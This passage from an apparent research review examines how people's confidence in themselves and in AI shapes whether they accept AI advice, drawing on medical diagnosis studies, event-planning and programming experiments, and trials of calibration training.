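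The clinicians' final diagnoses were correct in 95.9% of cases where they accepted the network's recommendation and 31.7% of cases where they rejected it. They chose fairly well which recommendations to reject, since the network was wrong in only 4% of those they accepted and at least 32% of those they rejected. They still rejected too many, because the network was so accurate that it was usually right even when a clinician had doubts.

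The 79.2% may overstate the network's influence, because clinicians can change their minds over three months without any advice. In 33 cases, they dropped a correct diagnosis that the network had confirmed.

The four studies with enough detail can be compared using the counts or percentages they report:

| Study | AI right | Right advice taken after a wrong first answer | Right answer lost after wrong advice | Cases ending in error: right advice rejected | Cases ending in error: right answer lost after wrong advice |
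|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 79% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 1.5% |
| Roser and colleagues | 85% | 36% | 29% | 15% | 2% |
| Maron and colleagues | 82% | 46% | 39% | 15% | 4% |
| Yi and colleagues | 95% | at least 84% | about 30% | at most 5.5% | 1% |

In every study, rejecting correct advice caused more errors than following wrong advice, partly because correct advice was much more common and the AIs were all more accurate than the average participant. With a worse AI, the same tendency to reject advice would have protected patients. The share of correct advice that clinicians accepted ranged from 10% to at least 84%, so it makes little sense to describe doctors in general as either resistant or gullible.

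### Confidence or experience

Yi and colleagues compared clinicians by level of experience and did not measure their confidence. Professors accepted the network's recommendation in 65.8% of disagreements, compared with 84.0% for senior residents. This difference may not reflect confidence, because professors were also more accurate and so had less reason to defer. Working alone, they were right on 78.7% of the images, against 65.0% for senior residents and 54.4% for junior residents.

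They still deferred too little, given how good the AI was. With its help, professors reached 89.7% and senior residents 93.8%. Junior residents accepted 79.7% of contrary recommendations, slightly fewer than the seniors, so acceptance did not simply fall as rank rose. With three professors and 76 disagreements between them and the network, one unusual professor could have produced much of the difference.

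Other studies suggest that experience can help doctors judge advice as well as resist it:

- **Mammograms:** *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a simulated AI that gave 12 wrong suggestions. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.
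- **Breast imaging:** *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) compared early-stage and advanced residents, 20 in all. The advanced residents' odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth of the others'. They had more confidence in the AI when it was right and much less when it was wrong.
- **Ear infections:** In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), the AI was right 86% of the time. Medical students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely both to follow it when it was wrong and to ignore it when it was right.

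Skill can explain why the students in the ear-infection study were worse at both rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, because a person who knows little about eardrums has no good way to tell which advice to take. Confidence can't explain this if its only effect is to make doctors keep their own answers, because they would then reject more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

Experience doesn't always help doctors use AI advice well. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists with more years of practice were more confident and trusted the AI less, but they were no more accurate. The four experts in Roser and colleagues' study were more confident than the other endoscopists, regardless of how well they performed. The experts corrected 28% of their mistakes after correct advice, compared with 38% for the others, and were no better at resisting wrong advice. They resemble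 the "perceived experts" in the finance experiment, though four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Jackson and colleagues' review also found mixed results. Of ten studies that related clinicians' expertise to their use of advice, five found that experts followed it less and five found no clear relationship. Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine advice on eight X-rays. The advice came from human experts, although the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's, and it was wrong on two of the X-rays. Among the radiologists, 27.5% gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, compared with 41.7% of the other physicians. Within each group, none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who was susceptible to wrong advice.

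#### Separating the two

Researchers can separate the effect of confidence from that of experience by comparing the same doctors on cases where they feel more and less sure. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) came closest to this in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They asked 302 people, mostly dermatologists and dermatology residents, to choose among seven diagnoses with help from a neural network that was right 80.3% of the time. They treated an answer that was quick for that person as a confident one.

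When the network disagreed with them, experts changed their diagnosis in 29.8% of the cases where they were confident and 53.9% of those where they were unsure. The least experienced participants tended to defer to the network even when they were confident. Confidence therefore still mattered, but experience seemed to affect whether people acted on it.

The experts were right to do so, because the network's help raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure and had no detectable benefit when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues concluded that experts who feel confident should ignore the AI or not use it. By the switching rule, that advice would be bad if the AI were more accurate than the experts' confident answers.

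Overall, participants changed 14.7% of their confident diagnoses and 37.5% of their unsure ones. Each participant was compared with themselves, so stable differences between people can't explain the gap, but differences in how hard the images were could. These percentages also include cases where the network agreed with the participant. The experts' figures cover only disagreements, but they have wide margins of error, and the most experienced group had only 15 people.

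Jackson and colleagues cite one other study in which less confident clinicians switched more often. *Trust in Machine Learning Driven Clinical Decision Support Tools Among Otolaryngologists* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with video examinations of the throat. Overall, the clinical evidence, like the experiments on other users, supports the idea that people hold on to answers they feel sure of. It gives less support to the idea that confidence itself protects doctors from bad advice.

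### Ordering another test

Most of these experiments required doctors to settle on a diagnosis, but in a clinic they can delay the decision and look for more evidence. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 heart specialists in the United Kingdom what they would do if an AI contradicted them about coronary artery disease. Most often, they said they would order further tests. Others said they would ask a colleague or go back through the patient's records.

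The cardiologists also stated how confident they would need to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action. The average was 69% when only they had found disease and 65% when only the AI had. Years of experience made no detectable difference to either figure. When only they had found disease, cardiologists who trusted AI tools more said they would need more confidence in their own diagnosis, by nearly 8 percentage points for each step on a five-point scale of confidence in AI tools.

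Under the switching rule, a threshold of 65 to 69% suits an AI that is right about two-thirds of the time, if both kinds of error are equally bad. It is too low for most of the systems in the experiments above. If missing the disease is worse than a false alarm, the cardiologists should also have needed more confidence to dismiss an AI that had found disease than one that had not, but on average they needed slightly less. They were answering about AI tools in general, with no stated accuracy, so they may act differently with a system they know.

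Dermatologists seem to take into account that missing a melanoma is worse than a false alarm. In Maron and colleagues' study, 72% of the changed diagnoses went from benign to malignant. Some of that imbalance is expected, because the dermatologists missed melanomas more often than they mistook harmless moles for cancer, so they had more missed melanomas to correct.

Further tests also add costs. Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that if false positives rose by one percentage point across the 61,000 heart scans of this type done in the United Kingdom each year, about 610 more patients would have unnecessary investigations, costing roughly £1.4 million. A study that recorded only whether doctors accepted or rejected the AI's diagnosis would measure neither this cost nor the errors that the extra tests caught.

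## Partial acceptance of AI-written plans, text and code

A doctor who sees an AI's diagnosis can adopt it, reject it or order another test. Someone who gets a draft from a chatbot has more choices. They can copy all of it, keep two paragraphs, rewrite it in their own words, ask for another version, or discard it after borrowing one idea. Before that, they decide whether to ask for a draft. Confidence may be linked to only some of these decisions, so a single count of acceptances can be misleading.

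### Measuring what people do with a draft

| What a person does | Possible measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a draft | Share of tasks on which they request one | What they do with it |
| Copies it | Similarity between the draft and the final text | Whether they read it carefully |
| Edits it | Number, size or type of changes | Whether the changes improve it |
| Checks it | Whether they fix a planted error or gap, or their own account of what they checked | Checks that find nothing wrong |
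| Discards it | Share of drafts they leave unused | Ideas they took from it |

In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed 962 exchanges with AI tools that 145 first-year software engineering students in Sydney recorded during their coursework. The students judged the output perfect in about 82% of exchanges and described how they had intervened in the other 172. Among the interventions that were clear enough to classify, 51% were edits to the output and 28% were changes to the prompt. A student who changes the prompt has rejected one draft but may accept the next, so the acceptance rate depends on whether researchers count drafts or tasks.

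About 74% of the interventions dealt with output that didn't suit the project, for example because it was too generic or too complicated, and only 17% dealt with errors. The usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance require a known correct answer, so they don't cover a draft that contains no mistakes but doesn't meet the client's needs.

### Cosine similarity

Researchers can estimate copying by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. In the simplest version, each number is how often a particular word appears. If *a* and *b* are the counts of the same word in the two texts:

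*cosine similarity = sum of (a × b) ÷ [√(sum of a²) × √(sum of b²)]*

With word counts, the result is 0 when the texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions.

If an AI's plan for a camping trip says "Book the campsite before Friday" and a user changes this to "Book the campsite after Friday", the two lines share four of their five words. Their similarity is 4 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.80, although the user has reversed the advice. Another user's version, "Reserve a pitch by Thursday", follows the advice closely but scores 0. Methods that represent meaning instead of counting words would score this paraphrase higher, but they can still give too little weight to a single changed word.

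Similarity also can't show where a text came from. Two people planning the same camping trip will both mention tents and food, so their plans would overlap somewhat without any advice. Someone who copied half the draft could also get the same middling score as someone who kept all of it and added an equal amount of new text.

Even exact copying is weak evidence of how carefully someone read the draft. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that a person who leaves an AI's text unedited may have thought hard before deciding that it needed no changes.

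### The event-planning experiments

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, by Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, measured requests, copying and a form of checking in the same task. People in the United States planned a staff retreat, a recruitment open day, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after planning each event, they rated from 1 to 7 their confidence in planning it and in an AI's information about it. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

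GPT-4 had written the advice earlier from a fixed prompt. This kept differences in prompting skill out of the results, but participants couldn't ask for anything else, as people often do when a draft is poor. The plans had no single right answer, so the AI had no accuracy rate. Instead, the researchers deleted a useful step from each text, such as transport to the campsite or invitations to the dinner, and checked whether participants' plans included it.

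#### Asking for advice and copying it

In the first experiment, in early 2024, 200 people could press a button to request advice. They did so for 81% of events. 126 people asked every time, and 16 never did.

People were more likely to ask when they were more confident in the AI and less likely when they were more confident in themselves. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about 5.2 (a log-odds coefficient of 1.64), while the same increase in self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.19 (a coefficient of −1.68). For someone with an 81% chance of asking, the first increase would raise the chance to about 96%, and the second would lower it to about 44%.

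Copying followed the same pattern, but its links to confidence were weak. When people had requested advice on a plan, its similarity to the AI's text was 0.02 higher for each standard deviation of confidence in the AI and 0.03 lower for each standard deviation of self-confidence. Both differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1, though they can't be compared directly with 1.64 and −1.68 because they are in units of similarity.

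This may be partly because the copying analysis excluded everyone who had declined advice, and they tended to be the most self-confident. An experiment that shows everyone a draft would miss the choice of whether to receive advice, which is where confidence seems to matter most here.

Of the plans that people wrote after requesting advice, 53% had a similarity above 0.80, compared with 5% of those they wrote without it. In the second experiment, in late 2024, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 146 people to receive advice on the second and third events and 154 to receive none. Similarity exceeded 0.80 for 25% of plans written with advice and 1% of those written without it. The researchers describe the high-similarity plans as verbatim copies, although a score above 0.80 doesn't prove exact copying. Because the second experiment assigned advice randomly, it does establish that the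 advice caused most of the close matches.

They also suggest that people who choose to get advice are more likely to hand over the whole task. But choice alone doesn't easily explain the fall from 53% to 25%. If the second group had behaved like the first, with a close-match rate of 53% in 81% of cases and 5% in the rest, its overall rate would have been about 44%. The format may also have mattered, because everyone in the second experiment saw bullet points, while some people in the first saw ordinary paragraphs.

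#### Confidence afterwards

The two experiments gave different results for self-confidence. The table shows how much higher confidence was after planning with advice than after planning without it, allowing for people's ratings beforehand:

| Difference, in standard deviations | People chose whether to get advice | Researchers assigned advice at random |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in oneself | −0.19 | 0.00 |
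| Confidence in the AI | +0.44 | +0.24 |

In the first experiment, people who declined advice ended up more confident in themselves than people who requested it. That doesn't show that advice lowers self-confidence. People may have declined when they already had good ideas for the event, which a rating from 1 to 7 wouldn't fully capture. They may also have discovered that they could write a plan unaided, or wanted to justify turning down help.

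Random assignment removes these differences between people who want advice and people who don't, and under it the average gap in self-confidence disappeared. Colombatto and colleagues still conclude that advice raised self-confidence, because ratings after the task depended less on earlier ratings in the group that received it. By their figures, people who started one standard deviation below average ended up about 0.11 standard deviations more confident with advice than similar people without it, while those who started one standard deviation above average ended up about 0.11 less confident. This is a narrowing of differences without an overall rise, and the evidence for the narrowing is weak (p = 0.042).

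The effect on confidence in the AI is much better supported. It was largest among people who had doubted the AI, who had good reason to become more confident in it after seeing useful advice. When people stated their confidence before the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, advice had no detectable effect on their confidence in themselves or in the AI. Self-confidence was slightly lower than it had been before the first event, whether or not people had received advice. Two pieces of advice may be too few to change what people think of themselves or of AI.

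The earlier finding that people who copied more gained more confidence doesn't show that copying caused the gain, because people chose how much to copy.

#### More complete plans with a missing step

| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice by choice: steps of a model plan included | 55% | 27% |
| Advice by choice: plans with the deleted step | 15% | 30% |
| Random advice: steps of a model plan included | 55.5% | 43.5% |
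| Random advice: deleted steps included | 18% | 25% |

Plans made with advice were more complete, but they were less likely to include the steps the researchers had deleted. Both differences were roughly twice as large when people chose whether to get advice as when it was assigned at random. People who declined advice covered only 27% of the model plan, much less than people who had no choice, so some of them may have just wanted to finish quickly. The random comparison is therefore a better guide to the effect of the advice, and it shows that advice raised completeness by about 12 percentage points and lowered inclusion of the deleted steps by about 7 points.

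Colombatto and colleagues take the missing steps as a sign that people didn't check the AI's text thoroughly. That is likely true of some of them, since the prize gave people a reason to look for gaps. Others may have compared the text with their own ideas and judged it good enough. A gap is also harder to notice than a false statement, because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with. Overall, people still produced fuller plans with the advice than without it. However, GPT-4 both wrote the advice and did the scoring, and it may have been quicker to recognise steps in its own wording.

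Confidence in the AI did not predict whether people added the deleted steps in either experiment. Self-confidence did in the second experiment, where people who scored one standard deviation higher included about 5 percentage points more of the steps. The link was about the same for people with and without advice, so confident planners probably think of more steps whether or not they have a draft to check.

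In the first experiment, among people who requested advice, those with more self-confidence wrote slightly less complete plans, probably because they copied less of the detailed advice. Completeness was about 2 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of self-confidence. Copying less resembles keeping a wrong answer out of confidence, but a shorter plan in one's own words may be more useful than a longer one that scores better.

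### Critical thinking at work

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. Each person described three real tasks they had used AI for, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5.

Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. One nurse, for instance, checked a ChatGPT pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients against hospital guidelines. The last column below applies each odds ratio to that 59%:

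| One more point of confidence in | Coefficient | Odds ratio for critical thinking | 59% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 0.50 | 42% |
| One's own ability to do it without AI | 0.26 | 1.30 | 65% |
| One's ability to evaluate the AI's output | 0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |

Users' confidence in the AI had the strongest link to acceptance of its output. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included confidence in the AI on the specific task, so people seem to judge the tool separately for each task.

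These results fit the planning experiments in one respect: people who rate the AI highly are more willing to use its work, and people who rate themselves highly are more inclined to think for themselves. But the survey did not measure acceptance. Someone can use a whole draft after thinking critically about it, or reject one without much thought.

The survey's other limits come from self-report. Participants rated their confidence after the task, so those who got a good draft may have overstated how much they had trusted the AI beforehand. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically, especially when they liked the result. They also say that their analysis doesn't establish causes.

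The survey also didn't record whether the AI's output was good. If people are confident in AI on tasks it does well, checking less may be a sensible use of their time. When explaining why they didn't think critically, 55 participants said the task was trivial and 44 said they had no time. One sales representative had a daily quota that left little time to reflect. Another 58 participants said they had difficulty judging the output, for example because they didn't know the subject. Their lack of scrutiny is more worrying, because they couldn't easily have found a mistake if they had looked.

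### Programmers

There is little direct evidence on programmers. A good test would record how sure they are of their own solution, show them an AI's code and measure how much of it they use. Each study below covers only part of this.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, come closest to measuring confidence and acceptance together. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a result meets a condition. They chose assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 so that half were wrong. The programmers correctly identified 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones.

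One function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion looked plausible but failed whenever the first list contained a shared number twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion approved it.

On the measures used earlier to separate habit from judgement, these programmers had a discrimination of about 0.6 and a bias of about −0.3, meaning they tended to accept. People in the ten datasets Berger and colleagues analysed tended to reject advice. The difference makes sense because those people had already committed to a different answer, while the programmers had no answer of their own.

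The programmers' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 whether they accepted or rejected an assertion, and whether they were right or wrong, so it couldn't be used to identify their mistakes. Comments that described an assertion incompletely raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment, but didn't make the programmers more accurate. Because these ratings measure final confidence, they can't show whether a programmer's initial confidence affects what they accept.

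The Sydney students' records suggest that students were more likely to accept an output when they were more confident in their own evaluation of it. Shakiba and Chaffey found that the same student was more confident when judging an output perfect than when noticing minor flaws. Finding a flaw may make people wonder what else they have missed. Harder tasks may also have made students less sure and led the AI to make more mistakes.

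O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked scientists who write code the three confidence questions from the knowledge-worker survey. In 2025 they collected 527 accounts of specific tasks, most involving ChatGPT. About 53% of the accounts they could classify mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person.

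Scientists' confidence in evaluating AI-written code was not reliably linked to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in themselves. Those with less than about four years of programming experience tended to rate the AI above themselves, and those with more experience tended to do the opposite, but both groups reported much the same checks.

#### Acceptance in software projects

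Companies and open-source projects have plenty of data on acceptance but rarely any on confidence. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, used industrial logs and found that developers who had accepted more suggestions were more likely to accept the next one. That could reflect habit, work that suits the tool, or confidence in it.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before adding them to a project. Projects accepted 83.8% of those written with coding agents and 91.0% of those written by people. Most rejections had little to do with faulty code, and in some cases another developer had already made the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that other studies disagree about whether projects accept agents' changes more or less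 often than people's. These rates don't measure how much reviewers trust AI.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners how they review AI-written and human-written changes. About 65% said they start with less trust in AI-written changes. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers connect confidence to acceptance more directly than the logs do, but they only describe what reviewers say they would do.

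Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. People may be poor judges of their own dependence on AI. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), nearly all the junior developers interviewed said that AI creates dependence in general, but nearly all denied being dependent themselves.

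In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem alone, then gave them an AI's solution that they could use in full, in part or not at all. The study measured adoption as the similarity between the AI's code and the final code. Comments in the AI's code affected adoption regardless of the programmers' expertise. The study did not test stated confidence, but researchers could fill this gap with a small change to the design.

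A rating after the first attempt would supply initial confidence, and the first attempt could also correct for code that was similar from the start:

*change in similarity = similarity of final code to the AI's − similarity of first attempt to the AI's*

Comparing each programmer's change in similarity across several problems would show whether they use less of the AI's code when they feel more confident in their own. Running both versions against the same tests would show whether using more of the AI's code helped.

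## Experiments that try to change confidence or acceptance

Asking programmers how sure they are before they see an AI's code would show whether confident programmers use less of it, but not whether their confidence is the reason. The puzzle, football and medical experiments have the same limit. The researchers compared answers that people already felt more or less sure of, and those answers differed in other ways too. To find out whether confidence makes people reject advice, researchers have to change people's confidence and measure whether acceptance changes.

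### What would show that confidence causes rejection

A student who works out one puzzle and guesses at another feels surer about the first, but can also see what is wrong with a different answer to it. Either could be the reason the student rejects the AI's answer. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for whether the student and the AI were right, but they didn't measure the student's understanding, which can differ greatly between two right answers.

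A better experiment would randomly assign people to something that raises or lowers their confidence in their first answers. It would have to leave alone everything else that affects switching. People in both groups would need to understand the problems equally well and get the same share of first answers right. They would also need to see the same advice, think equally well of the AI, and put the same effort into considering what it says. Then:

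*effect of one point of confidence = difference in switching rate ÷ difference in average confidence*

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* found that each extra point of confidence was associated with a 0.49 percentage point lower chance of switching. If this association were entirely causal, lowering confidence by 10 points would raise the switching rate by about 5 percentage points. Researchers would need roughly 1,600 disagreements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if answers from the same person tend to be similar.

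PsyPost describes a perception experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots alongside a partner. The researchers varied how consistently the dots moved, which affects people's confidence but not their accuracy. Comparing how often people switch to identical advice on the two kinds of display would be a fairly clean test of whether confidence affects acceptance.

Researchers working on AI advice have mostly tried to improve calibration instead. A good calibration method lowers confidence in wrong answers and raises it in right ones, so average confidence may hardly change. If confidence drives switching, the method should change which answers people give up, but not necessarily how many.

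### Calibration and reliance without an intervention

In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), Ma, Shi and colleagues report three studies of whether better-calibrated people make better use of AI. All three used the same task as Li and colleagues, predicting people's incomes from eight facts about them. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. It was right on 15 of the 20 cases in Study 1: nine of the ten where its confidence was high (90% on average) and six of the ten where it was low (60% on average).

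In Study 1, 94 people made a prediction, rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, saw the AI's prediction and made a final decision. People with a larger expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, tended to under-rely on the AI more (a correlation of 0.40) and also to over-rely on it more (0.34).

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Ma and colleagues used the older scoring method, which counts every wrong final answer as over-reliance or under-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. For example, two people might ignore the AI and say they are 80% sure of every answer. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their calibration errors are 0 and 20 points. If their mistakes are also unrelated to the AI's, the first person scores 20% on both over-reliance and under-reliance, and the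 second scores 40% on both. The person with worse calibration therefore gets worse reliance scores, even though neither person used the AI's advice.

The direction isn't stable either. In the income experiment by Li and colleagues, people with a larger calibration error over-relied less.

#### Four combinations of confidence and correctness

Ma and colleagues also sorted individual first answers by whether confidence matched correctness:

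| Confidence in first answer | First answer | Match? | Expected risk when the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | Yes | Lower |
| High | Wrong | No (overconfident) | Rejecting the AI's right answer |
| Low | Right | No (underconfident) | Accepting the AI's wrong answer |
| Low | Wrong | Yes | Lower |

When people disagreed with the AI, they ended up wrong more often if their confidence didn't match whether their first answer was right, meaning they were confident but wrong or unsure but right. This helps diagnose where errors arise, but it follows almost automatically from the link between confidence and switching. The user in the 200-case example switches in 19% of confident disagreements and 60% of unsure ones. Even if that user can't tell good advice from bad, they will end up wrong in 69% of the mismatched cases and 34% of the matched ones. The comparison therefore confirms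 that confident people keep their answers more often, but it doesn't show why.

The one random assignment in Study 1 determined whether participants saw the AI's confidence with each prediction; 50 did and 44 didn't. Those who saw it under-relied more and over-relied less, probably because it reminded them that the AI was unsure. Their own calibration was not detectably different from the other group's.

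### Three ways to improve calibration

In Study 2, Ma and colleagues removed the AI and randomly assigned 241 people to one of three calibration methods or a control group. Each person made 10 predictions without help and then 20 more.

Participants considered the opposite before rating their confidence. They wrote down which facts about the person favoured the other answer and the most likely reason their own answer could be wrong.

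**Betting.** Participants received 200 coins, worth $1 in total, and could bet up to 10 on each prediction. They won the amount they bet if they were right and lost it if they were wrong, but did not see their balance change.

**Feedback on calibration.** Participants first made 20 extra predictions. After each, they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither. They then saw a summary of their accuracy at different levels of confidence. The feedback stopped before the main task.

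| Method | Calibration compared with control | Accuracy compared with control | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Better | Better | More mental effort and a more complex process |
| Betting | No detectable difference | Better | No detectable loss in user experience |
| Feedback | Better | Better | Extra time, and a supply of cases with known answers |

People who considered the opposite also tended to like the process less. The control group was the worst calibrated, but its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two groups with improved calibration did. Users may therefore see no need for help that would benefit them.

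Ma and colleagues suggest that losing coins didn't motivate people enough. The largest possible bet was worth five cents. The payment rule has a deeper problem, though:

*expected gain = coins bet × (2 × chance of being right − 1)*

A bet makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so someone who wants the most money should then bet all 10 coins. A person who is 55% sure should bet as much as one who is 95% sure, which gives neither a reason to work out how sure they are. A rule that paid people for accurate probabilities would test the idea more fairly.

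All three methods made people more accurate, which makes the calibration results harder to interpret. Someone who is 80% confident but gets 65% of answers right can become better calibrated by getting more right, without becoming less confident. Ma and colleagues found no significant change in the share of answers that were overconfident or underconfident, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the methods changed people's confidence.

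### Calibration feedback with an AI

Ma and colleagues chose feedback for Study 3 because it had improved calibration without making the task more unpleasant. They gave 57 people the feedback session, while another 60 did only a few demonstration tasks. Everyone then made predictions with the AI, which was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence.

The feedback group was better calibrated, under-relied on the advice less, and was more accurate both before and after seeing it. Over-reliance did not change detectably.

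Most of the improvement seems to have come before the AI had any influence. The feedback group got 78% of its first answers right, already more than the AI did. Its final answers were more accurate still, but the further gain could be due to chance. In the other group, neither the first nor the final answers were more accurate than the AI's. The feedback group switched in 27% of disagreements, and its switching and agreement rates did not differ detectably from the other group's. The groups also did not differ detectably in accuracy on cases where people initially disagreed with the AI, a measure that depends less on how good their first answers were.

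Better first answers can lower under-reliance by themselves, because Study 3 scored it in the same way as Study 1. Suppose people switch in 27% of disagreements whether the AI is right or wrong, and never abandon an answer it confirms:

| First answers right | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22% | 49% |
| 78% | 16% | 43% |

Under-reliance falls by six points, although people use the advice no better than before. Over-reliance falls by the same amount, but the AI is right on 15 of 20 cases, so each person's over-reliance score is based on only five cases. This makes the score much noisier, which could be why Ma and colleagues detected a fall in under-reliance but not in over-reliance.

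One result does suggest that feedback affected how people used the advice. When people in the feedback group disagreed with the AI, their final answer more often matched whichever answer had been given with more confidence, theirs or the AI's. Feedback may have changed which answers they chose, or it may have changed only how confident they said they were in their first answers.

Going with the more confident side also led to some errors. The feedback group made fewer errors than the other group when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but more when it didn't. Good calibration doesn't eliminate these mismatches. An AI that is 60% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is perfectly calibrated, yet all six right answers come with low confidence. In the set of cases from Study 1, the AI's confidence matched its correctness on 13 of 20.

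Study 3 randomly assigned participants, so the conclusion that this training session helped people do the task is fairly secure. The study doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the training included 20 practice questions with answers. Comparing the feedback group with a third group that did the same practice and saw the answers, but learned nothing about its own calibration, would show the effect of the information about confidence. Ma and colleagues warn that the correlation in Study 1 does not establish causation, and say that calibrating people's self-confidence may not be enough to make their reliance appropriate.

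### Correcting overestimates of ability

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tried to correct people's view of their overall performance instead of their confidence in each answer. The researchers gave 249 people two sets of six logical reasoning questions, each with four options. Participants answered, saw advice designed to be right on four questions in each set, and answered again. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

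| First set of questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Right advice accepted after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Right first answer kept against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely on AI too little. But relying too little on AI could also make people count as overestimators. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right. One accepts some good advice and gets four, while the other rejects it, gets three, and so counts as an overestimator. Bad luck can also make people count as overestimators, since anyone who scores unusually low is more likely to have guessed too high.

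#### The tutorial

Between the two sets, half the participants did a four-question tutorial. They saw the right answer to each question and, if they had missed it, an explanation of why their choice was wrong. The other participants answered the same questions without feedback. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four questions.

Among the 87 people who took the tutorial and had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their use of advice changed in opposite directions:

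| Before → after the tutorial | Had overestimated (50 people) | Had underestimated (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 31% → 36% | 47% → 48% |
| Right advice accepted after a wrong first answer | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Right first answer kept against wrong advice | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |
| Final accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |

The decline among underestimators in the last three rows met the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues set to account for testing several hypotheses, but none of the improvements among overestimators did. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made underestimators too sure of themselves, or made them trust the AI less by showing its mistakes. Either effect should have made them switch less, but their switching rate stayed the same.

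Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for the pattern. Some of the underestimators had been lucky in the first set, and some of the overestimators had been unlucky. Even without a tutorial, we would expect both groups to move towards the overall average of 57%, and their estimates to become less wrong. Researchers could estimate how much of the change happens anyway by sorting the people who got no tutorial in the same way.

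He and colleagues also report that changes in self-assessment accounted for 59% of the improvement in overestimators' accuracy. Much of this follows arithmetically from their measure of self-assessment, which is a person's estimate minus their actual score. Someone who estimates four correct answers both times but improves from two to three appears to have corrected their self-assessment by one question, even though their view of themselves hasn't changed.

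He and colleagues assigned the tutorial at random, so comparing everyone who got it with everyone who didn't avoids these problems. On the second set, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, switching or any other measure of reliance at the strict threshold. The closest result was for accepting right advice (p = 0.031). He and colleagues think that benefits for overestimators cancelled out harm to underestimators. That is possible, but a tutorial with little effect on either would give the same result.

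#### Later extensions

*To Err Is AI!* (2024), a follow-up on training people to find an AI's errors, found that less competent participants were more likely to underestimate the AI. People can reject good advice because they think too highly of themselves or too little of the AI. These causes call for different training, and correcting self-confidence alone would miss the second. The paper also warns that the order of the examples in such training can bias what people learn.

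*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates how much people and AI could gain if designers raised or lowered users' confidence. It splits decisions at the median confidence rating and compares how often people accept the AI's answer in each half, separately for right and wrong advice. This approach would predict that making the user in the 200-case example unsure about a confident answer raises their chance of switching from 19% to 60%. The prediction holds only if confidence causes the whole difference. If the user keeps confident answers mainly because they understand those cases better, making them feel less sure would raise that chance much less.

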